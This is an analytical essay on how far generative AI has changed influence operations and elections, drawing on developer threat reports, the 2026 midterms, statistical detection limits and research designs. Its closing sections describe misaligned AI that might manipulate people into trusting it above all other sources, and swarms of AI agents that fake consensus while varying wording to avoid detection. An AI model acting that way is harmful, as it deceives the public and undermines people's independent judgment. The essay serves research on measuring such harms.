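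AI has clearly increased how much some operations publish, but publishing more has not reliably brought them a larger audience. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency that had used Claude to write and rewrite articles. The sites published at least 8,913 of these articles in about 20 languages, and most of the articles that Anthropic identified drew little visible response. Anthropic says it stopped the network before it could build an audience, but the network had at least a few months to find readers, because the agency registered the sites in mid-2025 and Anthropic's report covers accounts it disrupted from December 2025 onwards.

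Tweets from the Russian network Rybar suggest why volume may matter so little. One of its members had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most popular had more than 150,000 views, on an account with over 600,000 followers, and the least popular had 57, on an account with 827. The tweets weren't identical, so wording may explain some of the difference, but because they all came from the same prompt, the size of each account's existing audience is a much likelier explanation.

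There is little sign that AI has made propaganda more convincing. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that operators use AI for research, writing and translation, but have not gained breakthrough capabilities from it. The group's analysts also found videos from a pro-Russian campaign, Operation Overload, that appeared to use AI to imitate real journalists' voices. The campaign had long put false messages into videos with stolen media branding, so the voices improved a technique it already used.

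Changes in style may matter more than they seem to. At DC Weekly, rewriting hid that the articles were stolen, and in India it hid that many accounts were posting the same message. If this helps accounts stay active longer, it increases exposure, even though each post is no more persuasive than before.

### What developers can see

An AI developer can see an account, its prompts and the model's replies, and can search the internet for posts that match those replies. Because operators consult the model while they are still planning, the developer often sees an operation earlier than a social media company does. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't see an operation directly once it goes live, and then relies on public sources and other companies.

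Developers also miss what operators do with other tools. Anthropic found people using Claude to edit and write for Russian state media, but could not tell what share of the outlets' output involved Claude. OpenAI found a user who asked ChatGPT to write prompts for Google's Gemini. The Chinese programme ran open-weight models on its own machines.

In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who soon afterwards became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. Later that month, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The campaign had gone ahead despite the refusal, although a plan from ChatGPT might have made it better. The campaign seems to have achieved very little. OpenAI found YouTube videos with no more than four views, and the most popular image on the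 art site Pixiv had 108 views.

A developer also cannot see what the audience believes. View counts are a poor substitute, partly because operators can fake them. Anthropic found a Turkish company selling an election manipulation platform for Malaysia that let users set the number of artificial views for a politician's account, and one request was for a million views.

Anthropic nevertheless makes some claims about AI's contribution, including that Claude raised the output of individual state-media staff well beyond what they could have produced alone. That is plausible, but the report gives no figures for their output without Claude.

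### Rating how far an operation spreads

Threat reports usually rate operations on Ben Nimmo's Breakout Scale, which has six categories based on how far the content travels from the accounts that first posted it. Most of the examples in the table come from the reports already described. The last two come from OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026), which covers an Iranian operation that invented journalists and a Russian one that ran a fake think tank in Latin America.

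| Category | How far the content spread | Example | Main use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | Tweets praising a Kenyan minister | Writing tweets in batches of 50 |
| 2 | Several platforms, without reaching outsiders | The French agency's fake news sites | Writing and rewriting articles |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | Rybar | Writing and translating posts |
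| 4 | Mainstream media | Iran's invented journalists | Editing articles and drafting pitches to editors |
| 5 | Public comment by politicians | Russia's fake think tank | Writing internal reports |
| 6 | A policy response, other concrete action or a call for violence | None in these reports | – |

The Russian think tank was the first Category 5 operation that OpenAI had disrupted. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that it had real employees, who interviewed experts and apparently did not know that they were working for Russians. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that in most cases OpenAI did not see the operators using its models to create campaign content. The French agency relied on AI for its articles and reached only Category 2.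 The scale rates how far an operation spreads, whatever the reason, so a high rating does not necessarily mean that AI had a large effect.

The Impact-Risk Index, from the research group EU DisinfoLab, rates false claims from 0 to 1. Miguel Serrano, Sessa and Lesplingart (2025) updated it to account for AI. Researchers score a claim on eight indicators, divide each score by the maximum and average the results. Scores up to 0.25 count as low, up to 0.50 as moderate, up to 0.75 as high, and higher scores as alarming.

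One good test is the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts whose website ranked countries by "sovereignty" in a way that flattered Russia. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts promoting the site. The site's articles did not come from OpenAI's models. In a sample of 36 articles linked to its experts, 34 were copied from other people's work. OpenAI put the campaign at the lower end of Category 3.

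The table applies the index to this campaign and to an imaginary version in which people wrote the same posts and reached the same audience. The index is meant for single hoaxes, so some of the scores are judgement calls.

| Indicator | With ChatGPT | Without AI | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares and reactions | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | Probably few, but one point for AI-written replies to real users |
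| Views | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Low for typical posts |
| Platforms | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | Five platforms, with signs of coordination |
| Languages | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | English and German, with an extra point for AI translation |
| Mainstream media | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | No coverage reported |
| Type of actor | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | One point for undisclosed AI personas |
| Formats | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | Mostly text |
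| Call to action | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | Only requests to follow a channel |
| **Average** | **0.29 (moderate)** | **0.16 (low)** | |

The version with AI scores nearly twice as high, although the audience is the same in both columns. The whole increase comes from the index's rules, which give points for using AI on the assumption that it makes a campaign more harmful. Both versions would get the same rating on the Breakout Scale.

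Neither method estimates the marginal effect of ChatGPT, which was probably small. Without it, the operators would still have had their website, stolen articles and sovereignty ranking, but they would have needed someone to write the short posts, which few people saw. Using ChatGPT may even have hurt the campaign, since OpenAI discovered the rest of it by investigating those posts.

EU DisinfoLab compared its index with the Breakout Scale and four other frameworks and concluded that all of them involve some speculation. Most do not clearly separate potential impact, which researchers infer from views and shares, from effective impact, which is a real change in attitudes or behaviour. Researchers would usually have to study the audience to show effective impact.

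### Which operations come to light

All of these cases involve operations that somebody caught, and careless operations are easier to catch. DC Weekly published its model's notes by mistake. Several of the Iranians whom Anthropic banned had used foreign phone numbers to hide their location, but then told Claude who employed them. A more careful group would run an open-weight model privately and check its articles before publishing them, so the known operations may make AI propaganda look less effective than it is.

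There is also some bias in the other direction. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones, so the average misuse may be even less effective than the cases in its report. Developers also decide which cases to publish, and they may have interests of their own. For example, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) concerns Chinese campaigns against American data centres and OpenAI itself. OpenAI did report that the campaigns reached hardly anyone, and it rated the activity Category 1.

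AI-written text is also hard to recognise once it leaves the developer's platform. OpenAI found operators who removed the em-dashes from ChatGPT's articles or asked it to write like a human journalist. Google's analysts had not found any of the propaganda that operators made with Gemini in circulation, perhaps because the operators never published it or because they edited it beyond recognition. In a before-and-after study, undetected AI text in the "before" period would make the two periods look more alike and hide part of AI's effect.

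Much of the evidence about success comes from the operators, who want to impress whoever pays them. The Iranian group's internal reports appeared to inflate its results with misleading calculations, according to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*. The Russians behind the fake think tank asked ChatGPT to find incidents in Latin America that they could take credit for, even if they had played no part in them. Anyone who believed their reports would have blamed the operation, and perhaps AI, for events that neither had caused.

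## Elections and the problem of many causes

AI's effect on an election is harder to judge than its effect on a single influence operation, because the economy, the candidates, the news and thousands of competing messages also affect the result.

### The 2024 elections

Nearly half the world's population could vote in national elections in 2023 and 2024, and many commentators warned that AI would flood those elections with fakes. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a review for the Knight Institute at Columbia University, Simon and Altay (2025) conclude that the large effects predicted did not appear. In their view, politicians' willingness to lie and break norms mattered far more.

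*‘Not the AI election’* (Tuquero, 2024) reports that false claims about vote counts, postal ballots and voting machines spread widely in the United States, but mostly as text, video or pictures taken out of context. The AI content that spread furthest tended to support stories already in circulation. After Donald Trump and JD Vance falsely claimed that Haitians were eating pets in Springfield, Ohio, large numbers of AI images of the supposed abuse appeared online. The images probably added little to a claim that a presidential candidate was already making.

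Much of Simon and Altay's case rests on older research on campaigns. The 2024 American election cycle cost more than $15 billion, but political advertising usually has very small effects. In a 2017 analysis that they cite, Kalla and Broockman pooled 40 field experiments and estimated that the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections is zero. Aggarwal and colleagues later showed about 1.7 million voters an average of 754 advertisements each over eight months, and found only small effects on turnout. If ordinary advertising barely changes votes, using AI to make it cheaper should add little to its effect.

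Simon and Altay also argue that a shortage of falsehoods has never limited misinformation. People who want false stories can already find plenty, and a propagandist can make one by slowing down a video or putting a false caption on an old photograph. More convincing fakes would therefore add little unless people wanted more false stories.

These arguments apply better to advertisements and fake pictures than to chatbots, which moved opinions much more in experiments. Campaigns also made little use of AI in 2024, so that year's results can't show what happens when they use it heavily. Most teams used it for low-stakes work such as drafting emails, according to a report that Simon and Altay cite from the Democratic-aligned group Higher Ground Labs.

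Voters' habits have also changed since then. Simon and Altay cite a 2025 survey in which 7% of people used generative AI for news. The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections?* (2026) describes a survey of American voters before the 2026 midterms. One in five planned to use AI to look into a race, and about twice as many had already received election details from an AI search summary. The surveys asked different questions, but AI had clearly become a more common source of election information.

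### AI advertisements in the 2026 midterms

The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, identified less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated advertisements in the 2024 cycle, according to NDTV's *AI-Generated Political Ads Flood US Midterms, Raising Deepfake Concerns* (2026). By the last weekend before the 2026 midterms, the project had found close to 300 such advertisements, with more than $187 million spent on them, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections*. One showed Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11". Another showed James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, defacing a Bible with a crayon.

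Both men won, and the Democrats won nationally by a landslide. More than 90% of spending on AI advertisements had supported Republicans, according to NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). Basil Smikle, a Democratic strategist, told NHPR that many of the advertisements may have failed because they were absurd. One showed El-Sayed and three other left-wing politicians plotting inside a Trojan horse.

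The $187 million is the estimated cost of showing the advertisements, not of making them with AI. It covers any advertisement that the researchers believed AI had generated or enhanced. Salon's *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (2026), by members of the project, describes some that used AI only to improve the visuals and looked much like advertisements from before AI, so part of the money paid for fairly ordinary advertising. But the researchers call their totals an undercount because they must have missed some uses of AI.

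Even $187 million was a small part of campaign spending. In two weeks of early autumn, the two sides spent $463 million on advertisements for Senate races alone, according to figures in the Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026).

The Texas race shows why the advertisements can't be judged by who won. In the Republican primary, an advertisement supporting Ken Paxton showed his opponent, John Cornyn, dancing with a Democratic congresswoman. Paxton won the primary, then lost to Talarico in November after more deepfake advertisements. The results alone would suggest that AI helped him only in the primary, but the obvious difference between the two elections is that he faced a different opponent and a different electorate.

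Use of AI also differed by party, with Republicans embracing it while most Democratic operatives held back, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026). Comparing campaigns that used AI with those that didn't therefore largely means comparing Republicans with Democrats, in a year when many voters were unhappy with the Republicans. Republicans were also outspending Democrats on Senate advertising of all kinds in early autumn, so their losses are no better evidence that AI advertisements are ineffective than that advertising in general is.

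For a campaign, the baseline is usually the advertisement it would have made without AI. A group that had bought airtime to attack El-Sayed would probably have run an attack advertisement anyway, using actors or old news footage. The marginal effect of AI is the difference in effect between the two advertisements, plus the effect of whatever the campaign did with the money it saved on production. Researchers could measure most of this effect by randomly showing people one version or the other, without waiting for an election.

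### The argument from absence

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, contrasts these disappointing results with the laboratory evidence, including Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that AI beat champion debaters. He argues that every campaign and intelligence agency has access to persuasive models, so if the models were as powerful in the world as in experiments, somebody should have had visible success with them.

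He finds no sign that AI messages changed many minds. The party that bought most of the AI advertisements lost badly, few voters replied to campaign chatbots, and the foreign operations in OpenAI's first report had almost no audience. He also argues that if they had, the Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. Experiments find larger effects, he argues, because participants volunteer their attention, which persuaders elsewhere have to win. If he is right, the risk from this kind of persuasion is much lower than the laboratory results suggest.

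This is a good argument against very large effects. Suppose, with invented figures, that before the election someone considers three possibilities equally likely: AI has no effect on the vote, an effect of a tenth of a point, or an effect of five points. The chance of seeing no obvious swing is 95% if there is no effect, 94% if the effect is a tenth of a point and 10% if it is five points. After seeing no swing, the probability of a five-point effect falls from 33% to:

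0.10 ÷ (0.95 + 0.94 + 0.10) ≈ 5%

The other two possibilities remain almost equally likely, at 48% and 47%, because seeing no effect is evidence only against effects that would have been visible.

The polls are weaker evidence than Tadepalli suggests. Pollsters interview people who have already seen months of advertising, so the polls already reflect any effect it has had. The Wesleyan researchers had identified just under $80 million of AI advertising by 4 September, more than two-fifths of the final total. Polls also miss for other reasons, such as wrong guesses about who will vote. Without the AI advertisements, the polls might have underestimated the Democrats by five points instead of four.

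The two bodies of evidence also concern different media. Most of the experiments that impressed Tadepalli tested conversations, while the $187 million paid for videos. If a cartoonish video fails, that isn't evidence that a chatbot can't win an argument. Campaign chatbots are closer to what the experiments tested, but they had too few conversations to affect a national result.

Safeguards may be part of the explanation too. In 2024, OpenAI banned campaigns from using its services and Meta required political advertisers to disclose AI use. Daniel Schiff, a policy researcher at Purdue University, told Tuquero that the attention to AI's potential harms did matter. If the safeguards helped, the quiet election is evidence about AI with them in place, and removing them could raise the risk. But nobody has shown how much they achieved. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher in Singapore, told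 CNA that it was too early to say whether the 2026 safeguards had worked.

Some operations may also have escaped notice. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told CNA that some attempts to sway the midterms may come to light much later, and that those targeted have reason to keep quiet. This is plausible but deserves limited weight, because anyone could use it to explain away any lack of evidence.

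Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, largely shares Tadepalli's view of the present. He gives the weak real-world signs more weight than the experiments, and guesses that AI's overall persuasive ability lies between that of a typical person and a typical professional. But he thinks experiments may not show everything a model can do, partly because researchers face ethical limits that a manipulator would ignore. The lack of visible effects so far may mean that few skilled people have tried hard, in which case it is a poor guide to the next election.

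### Why a tenth of a point is invisible

Small effects are worth taking seriously, because they are roughly what the laboratory evidence predicts once exposure is taken into account. In the American experiment by Lin and colleagues, a pro-Harris chatbot raised the share of people who said they would vote for her by 2.1 points. If 5% of a state's voters had talked to such a chatbot, her share across the whole state would have risen by:

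0.05 × 2.1 ≈ 0.1 points

Even this may be too high. David Rand, one of the researchers, pointed out that intending to vote a certain way is different from doing so, according to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025).

In a state with 4 million voters, a tenth of a percentage point is 4,000 people. If they all switch from one candidate to the other, the margin changes by 8,000 votes, which could decide a very close race.

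To find those votes in the result, an analyst would have to know what the result would have been without the chatbot, to within less than a tenth of a point. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points. To shrink the margin to a tenth of a point, pollsters would need a sample of:

0.25 × (1.96 ÷ 0.001)² ≈ 960,000 people

Even a sample that large would not remove errors that polls share, such as their four-point miss in 2026.

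Detecting a small effect of AI on vote share would take far more races than one midterm provides. Suppose polls typically miss a candidate's share by two percentage points, campaigns use AI in half the races, and the polling errors are independent. An analyst would need about 12,500 races for an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.1 percentage points. A midterm fills about 470 seats in Congress, so this would take about 27 midterms, or more than a century. In reality, the errors are not independent, because polls tend to err in the same direction across the country. Even with enough races, campaigns' reasons for using AI would bias the comparison.

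### Causes that depend on each other

AI's effect can depend on other causes, which would be a difficulty even with perfect data. In the invented example below, the figures are units of harm from false stories during an election. Platform amplification means a social media company's software promotes the stories to more users.

| | No amplification | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| **No AI** | 10 | 14 |
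| **AI** | 12 | 30 |

AI adds 12 − 10 = 2 units of harm without amplification and 30 − 14 = 16 with it. This difference could arise if AI produced many versions of a story and the platform's software then found and promoted the most popular one. Few people would see the extra versions on a platform that promoted nothing.

Both answers are correct, because AI adds 2 units without amplification and 16 with it. Amplification likewise adds 4 units without AI and 18 with it, so an estimate of either contribution must specify whether the other cause is present. If AI's critics attribute 16 units to AI and the platform's critics attribute 18 to amplification, their claims add up to 34 units, although the total increase was only 20.

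Averaging avoids the double counting. AI's average contribution is (2 + 16) ÷ 2 = 9, and amplification's is (4 + 18) ÷ 2 = 11, which add up to 20. Economists call these averages Shapley values and use them to divide a joint cost or profit. They may be a fair way to divide blame, but they are a poor guide to policy because no decision in the example would change harm by 9. If amplification will continue, removing AI would prevent 16 units of harm. If the platform is about to end amplification, removing AI would prevent only 2 more.

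The example also shows that a result can become outdated even if the model does not change. A researcher who tested AI on a platform with no amplification would have correctly reported a small effect, but the effect would have grown eightfold once the platform changed its software.

### Four questions for measuring change

AI is often used with other technologies. Lai, Nimmo and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence*, describe a workshop at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, where sixteen investigators and researchers discussed how to measure AI's effects. The participants found it hard to separate the effects of generative AI from those of the platforms that distribute its output. They also had little earlier research to build on. Of 86 articles on the harms of generative AI to the information environment, only nine claimed to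 measure any impact, all with one-off laboratory studies.

The participants settled on four questions that a study has to answer:

- How can researchers reliably tell that AI generated a piece of content?
- What baseline will they measure change against?
- Is the system they are studying fairly controlled, like a hospital, or sprawling, like a whole society?
- What else influences the system, and how can they account for it?

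People can detect some AI content by its visible flaws, such as mismatched eyes in a portrait, but these become rarer as models improve. Software classifiers vary in reliability. A developer can add a hidden watermark to its model's output, but others can remove or fake it, and someone running an open-weight model may never add one. The Wesleyan researchers searched for disclaimers, followed news reports and used trained students to flag suspicious advertisements, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). Searching for disclaimers alone would have missed 69% of the advertisements they had identified by September.

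A baseline is easiest to find where somebody kept records before AI arrived. Fraud victims were reporting their losses to the authorities long before voice-cloning scams, so researchers can check whether losses have risen. Most work on influence operations, by contrast, consists of separate case studies that nobody has combined into a regular series. Lai and colleagues point out that some questions need two baselines. To test whether fake scientific articles are undermining trust in science, for example, researchers would need earlier figures on both unreliable articles and public opinion.

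Hospital staff can record each use of AI and compare it with what happens to the patient, but nobody keeps such a record for a society. Freedom House rates countries' political freedom on 25 factors, and AI could affect several of them in different directions.

One of the workshop's scenarios was that false AI-generated information might stop people from evacuating before a disaster. But in past disasters, people also stayed for practical reasons. Some never received the order, did not understand it or could not afford to leave. A study that ignored these reasons could blame AI for decisions it did not influence.

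Lai and colleagues therefore recommend narrower questions than whether AI harms democracy. Researchers could survey people who had planned to vote, ask what information they relied on and check whether it sent them to the right polling place. If AI-generated content had sent some of them to the wrong one, researchers could count the lost votes. Such a study would address only a small part of the fear about elections, but it would have a clear outcome and a fairly short chain of causes.

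### How much misinformation AI makes

Counting AI-made falsehoods seems a more direct approach. The News Literacy Project, an American education group, catalogued about 1,000 examples of misinformation from the 2024 presidential election and found that 6% involved generative AI, according to VICE's *Did AI Deepfakes Change the 2024 US Election?*. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found only 27 viral pieces of AI-generated content during that year's European elections, and these mainly reached people who already agreed with them.

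These counts are good evidence against the prediction that AI fakes would dominate the 2024 elections. But they are two years old, and the growth in AI advertising suggests a new count would be higher. They also include only known examples, which are not a random sample of everything false that people saw.

Errors in detection can distort such a figure considerably. Suppose AI really made 60 of 1,000 false posts, and a detector catches 90% of those but also wrongly flags 5% of the 940 that people made:

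60 × 0.90 + 940 × 0.05 = 54 + 47 = 101

The researchers would report that AI wrote 10% of the posts when the true share was 6%, and people would have written almost half of the posts they flagged. They could correct the total if they knew the detector's error rates, but those rates change as models improve. A detector that misses most AI-written text would instead lead them to underestimate AI's share.

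Even an exact count of AI-made posts would not measure their impact. If AI made 60 out of 1,000 false posts, the prevalence would be 6% whether those posts received almost none of the views or one of them received half. The views may also be harmless if nobody believes the post, or if everybody who believes it already believed the claim before seeing it.

Researchers also can't learn from a count of AI fakes what propagandists would have posted without AI. The count misses other harm AI can do, such as helping a campaign choose which true but misleading story to promote. It is more useful as an early warning. If it rose sharply, researchers would know where to look for effects. A very low count would mean that AI fakes could have done only limited harm, unless a few of them had a huge audience.

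### Designs that could isolate AI's effect

Researchers can do better by finding or creating differences in access to AI that have nothing to do with who wants to use it.

Platforms can create such differences deliberately. In a study that Simon and Altay describe, Allcott and colleagues removed political advertisements from some users' Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election. They found no effect on turnout, opinions of the candidates or several other outcomes. A platform could run a similar experiment that removes only AI-generated political advertisements. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of a tenth of a percentage point in an outcome such as turnout, it would need about 3.9 million people in each group, which is feasible only for a very large platform. Researchers could check turnout in public records, but because votes are secret, they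 would have to use surveys to learn which candidate people chose.

The same method can deal with causes that depend on each other. A platform could randomly divide users into four groups, hiding AI-generated political content from one, switching off amplification for another, doing both for a third, and changing nothing for the fourth. The outcomes would fill in the four cells of the earlier table. Such an experiment only takes content away, so it avoids the ethical problem of showing people more disinformation. It would still miss some effects, because users who never see an AI fake may hear about it from friends who did.

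Researchers who cannot run an experiment can look for a natural one, in which an outside event changes access to AI models for some people and not others. Lai and colleagues mention policy changes as one source. American states have introduced rules on AI in elections at different times. Tuquero reports that sixteen passed laws in the 2024 cycle, and NHPR reports that about 30 had laws on deepfakes in campaign advertisements by the 2026 midterms.

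Researchers could compare how much opinions change in states that adopt a law and in states that don't. Suppose belief in a false story about a candidate rises from 20% to 23% in the states with a new law and from 21% to 27% in the others. The estimated effect of the law is:

(23 − 20) − (27 − 21) = −3 percentage points

The subtraction removes fixed differences between the states and any national trend they share. It gives the right answer only if belief would have risen equally in both groups without the law, which researchers can partly check by looking at earlier years. The estimate would be too small if online advertisements crossed state lines. It would also measure the effect of the law, not of AI itself, and some of these laws require only a disclaimer or not even that.

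Companies also often release a feature in some places before others. If an AI search summary reached half the country a month before an election, researchers could compare what voters in each half knew about the candidates. This would be especially useful for studying ordinary assistants, which are not included in counts of advertisements and fakes. The company would have to choose the places at random, or at least for reasons unrelated to politics.

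An outage has a similar effect for a few hours. Suppose a network of suspicious accounts normally publishes 1,000 posts an hour, but only 700 while a popular chatbot is offline, and ordinary accounts post as usual. The chatbot was probably contributing about 300 posts an hour beyond what the operators could quickly produce by other means. If the operators had instead kept up their output by switching to a rival model, the chatbot's marginal contribution would have been close to zero. However, outages are too short to show much about voters' beliefs, and they would not affect operators who schedule posts in advance.

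All of these designs depend on data that companies control, such as AI developers' records of prompts and social media platforms' records of who viewed which posts. Independent researchers usually have this data only if a company chooses to share it, and Saifuddin Ahmed described this reliance to CNA as problematic. Private messaging apps are even harder to study. Linking the records would require strict privacy protections because researchers would be handling people's conversations and political views. Researchers would also need to arrange access before the campaign starts so that they could record a baseline and assign users to groups.

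## Theories of how capability turns into harm

Even researchers with full access to company data would have to decide what to look for, and that depends on how they think AI causes harm. The six main theories differ on what AI changes about persuasion, and therefore on whether better models increase the harm and what would count as a warning sign.

### Cheaper content

In 2023, Josh Goldstein and colleagues set out a theory that models can cause harm by making propaganda cheaper to produce. Propagandists have always needed people to write posts, translate them and answer replies. If a model does this work for almost nothing, existing operations can publish far more, groups that could never pay a staff of writers can start their own, and more falsehoods reach more people. If the theory is right, harm depends on how cheap and available models are, and it should grow as good open-weight models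 spread, even if each post is no more convincing than before.

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in the same year that demand and attention, not supply, limit misinformation. People already have far more than they can read, so extra posts mostly compete with one another. Simon adds that changing a view someone already holds is even harder than getting their attention.

The 2026 midterms mostly support the objection. Cyabra, a company that monitors social media, examined about 274,000 posts on six races and judged that roughly one in nine showed signs of inauthentic activity, according to UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections*. But real users accounted for 99.8% of views on X. If one in nine posts on X was inauthentic too, the average fake post got about a sixtieth as many views as a genuine one:

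(0.2 ÷ 11.1) ÷ (99.8 ÷ 88.9) ≈ 0.016

People ran some of these accounts by hand, so the figure describes fake accounts in general, not AI.

A Russian campaign known as Matryoshka had similar trouble. It flooded X with fake news reports before the midterms, many of them attacking Democrats, but most never spread widely. According to Deschide.md's *Operațiunea Matrioșka și armata de boți a lui Putin*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, one video about James Talarico had 35,000 views although the account that posted it had 35 followers. Views of such posts tended to jump within an hour and then stop rising, a sign that they came from bots.

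The objection is weaker where a propagandist can reach an audience that someone else has built. Cyabra found that bots wrote one in four replies to posts by Georgia's candidates for governor, and anyone who opened those posts might have seen the bots' replies. Answering thousands of posts by hand takes a large staff, so labour may well be what limits this kind of campaign.

Models also don't replace all the human labour an operation needs. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), a study of the risks in Mali and Ethiopia, points out that models are weaker in many African languages and that an operation there still needs local people for their judgement, contacts and credibility. But the same weakness makes automated moderation less effective in those languages, so it doesn't only protect the people who speak them.

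The theory would be weakened if AI multiplied the number of false posts but the number of times real people viewed them stayed level. DC Weekly more than doubled its output after it adopted GPT-3, but without readership figures, this case can't show whether the theory holds.

### More persuasive models

AI could also do more harm by getting better at changing minds. Each person who reads a message or talks to a chatbot would then be more likely to form a false belief or act against their own interests. The main disagreement is whether this danger grows gradually or suddenly.

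The best evidence for gradual growth comes from *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 24 models of very different sizes wrote 720 short messages on 10 American political issues. An earlier version of the paper, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), reported results from 25,982 participants. A model of average size moved readers 5.8 points, and each tenfold increase in parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) added about 2.9 points.

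Returns to model size therefore diminish sharply. Increasing a model from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters makes it 2.9 points more persuasive, but gaining another 2.9 points requires 700 billion parameters. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, the leading commercial models in the study, were not significantly more persuasive than a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters.

Hackenburg and colleagues also examined why larger models did better. They scored each message on whether it was coherent, stayed on topic and argued for the right side. Once they adjusted for this score, they could no longer detect any advantage from size. The leading models already had perfect scores, which suggests that short messages had little room to improve. However, the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance and had not trained any of the models to persuade.

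Conversations may have more room for improvement. In 2025 experiments with 19 models, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a tenfold increase in computing power for training added 1.6 points. The gain was 1.8 points among models they had post-trained in the same way, but only 0.3 (interval −1.2 to 1.9) among models with their developers' own post-training. Differences in post-training may have hidden any benefit from computing power in the second group.

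Chen and colleagues attribute newer chatbots' lead over campaign advertisements to gains in general capability. This is plausible, but companies change a model's size, data and post-training together, so the experiments can't show which of these mattered. Grok 4 fits the capability explanation poorly. Its developer, xAI, reported that it scored twice as high as OpenAI's o3 on an expert-level exam, yet it was the least persuasive of the four models Chen and colleagues tested in November 2025. On the minimum wage, it changed the minds of 10.7 people in a hundred, compared with 16.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

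A gradual rise in persuasiveness could still cause sudden harm, because a small shift in votes can change who wins a close election. An extra half-point of vote share might make no difference in ten races but decide the eleventh.

Other writers expect persuasiveness itself to jump. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay from the time of GPT-3 that draws heavily on the researcher Carl Shulman's ideas, proposes a test for "highly competent persuasion". A person learns that they will talk to an AI that may lie and show them fake evidence, then talks to it for as long as they like. The AI passes if there is a 50% chance that the person trusts it more than any other source for the next few days.

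The test also suggests why there might be a threshold. An ordinary persuader has to win each argument separately, and the effect fades. An AI that has become someone's most trusted source can renew the effect whenever they come back and tell them which other sources to ignore. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* adds that a powerful system could also influence the person's allies and nearly everything the person reads, leaving the person with few independent people to ask.

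The usual reply is that people have always been able to gain by manipulating one another, so natural selection should have made them hard to exploit. The essay accepts this for short encounters with strangers, and notes that only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. But partners and friends probably influence people much more than canvassers do, and an AI companion could spend as much time with someone as a partner does. The essay gives estimates it calls "very made-up": a 15% chance that highly competent persuasion arrives at least a year before AI can plan strategically over long periods, a 30% chance of a companion as influential as a charismatic partner, and a 30% chance of an assistant that people trust above their friends.

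AI has since out-persuaded champion debaters without any such jump, and most of its effect faded within months. Outperforming the best humans is therefore not the threshold that matters, at least in a single text conversation.

If conversations with much larger models, all post-trained in the same way, stopped producing larger effects, that would count against gradual growth. A threshold is harder to rule out, because its proponents can always say it lies further ahead. Researchers could at least run the essay's test on each new generation of models. If almost nobody came to trust the AI above other sources, even after several large advances in capability, a threshold would look much less likely.

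### Coordinated agents and fake consensus

People often judge an opinion by how many others seem to hold it. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could exploit this habit without writing especially persuasive arguments. It describes swarms of AI agents, systems that act on their own over many steps. These agents keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying their wording, adapt to people's reactions, need little supervision and can work across several platforms. By joining separate communities and voicing the same view in each, they could make it seem widely held, which the paper calls synthetic consensus.

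A crowd of accounts run by one operator misleads people by making one source look like many. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a mayor took bribes, or odds of 1 to 4, and doubles the odds for each accuser who seems independent. Three accusers raise the odds to 8 to 4, or a 67% chance. If one operator runs all three accounts, the odds should have doubled only once, to 2 to 4, or a 33% chance.

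Better models would make swarms harder to detect. Older bot networks could be spotted because they posted identical text at the same moment, whereas agents can vary their slang, timing and opinions on other subjects. Agents could also test many versions of a message and spread the ones that worked. Schroeder and colleagues think this could overcome some of the limits on operations run by people. They note that in 2016, 1% of Twitter users accounted for 70% of exposure to the Internet Research Agency's posts, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

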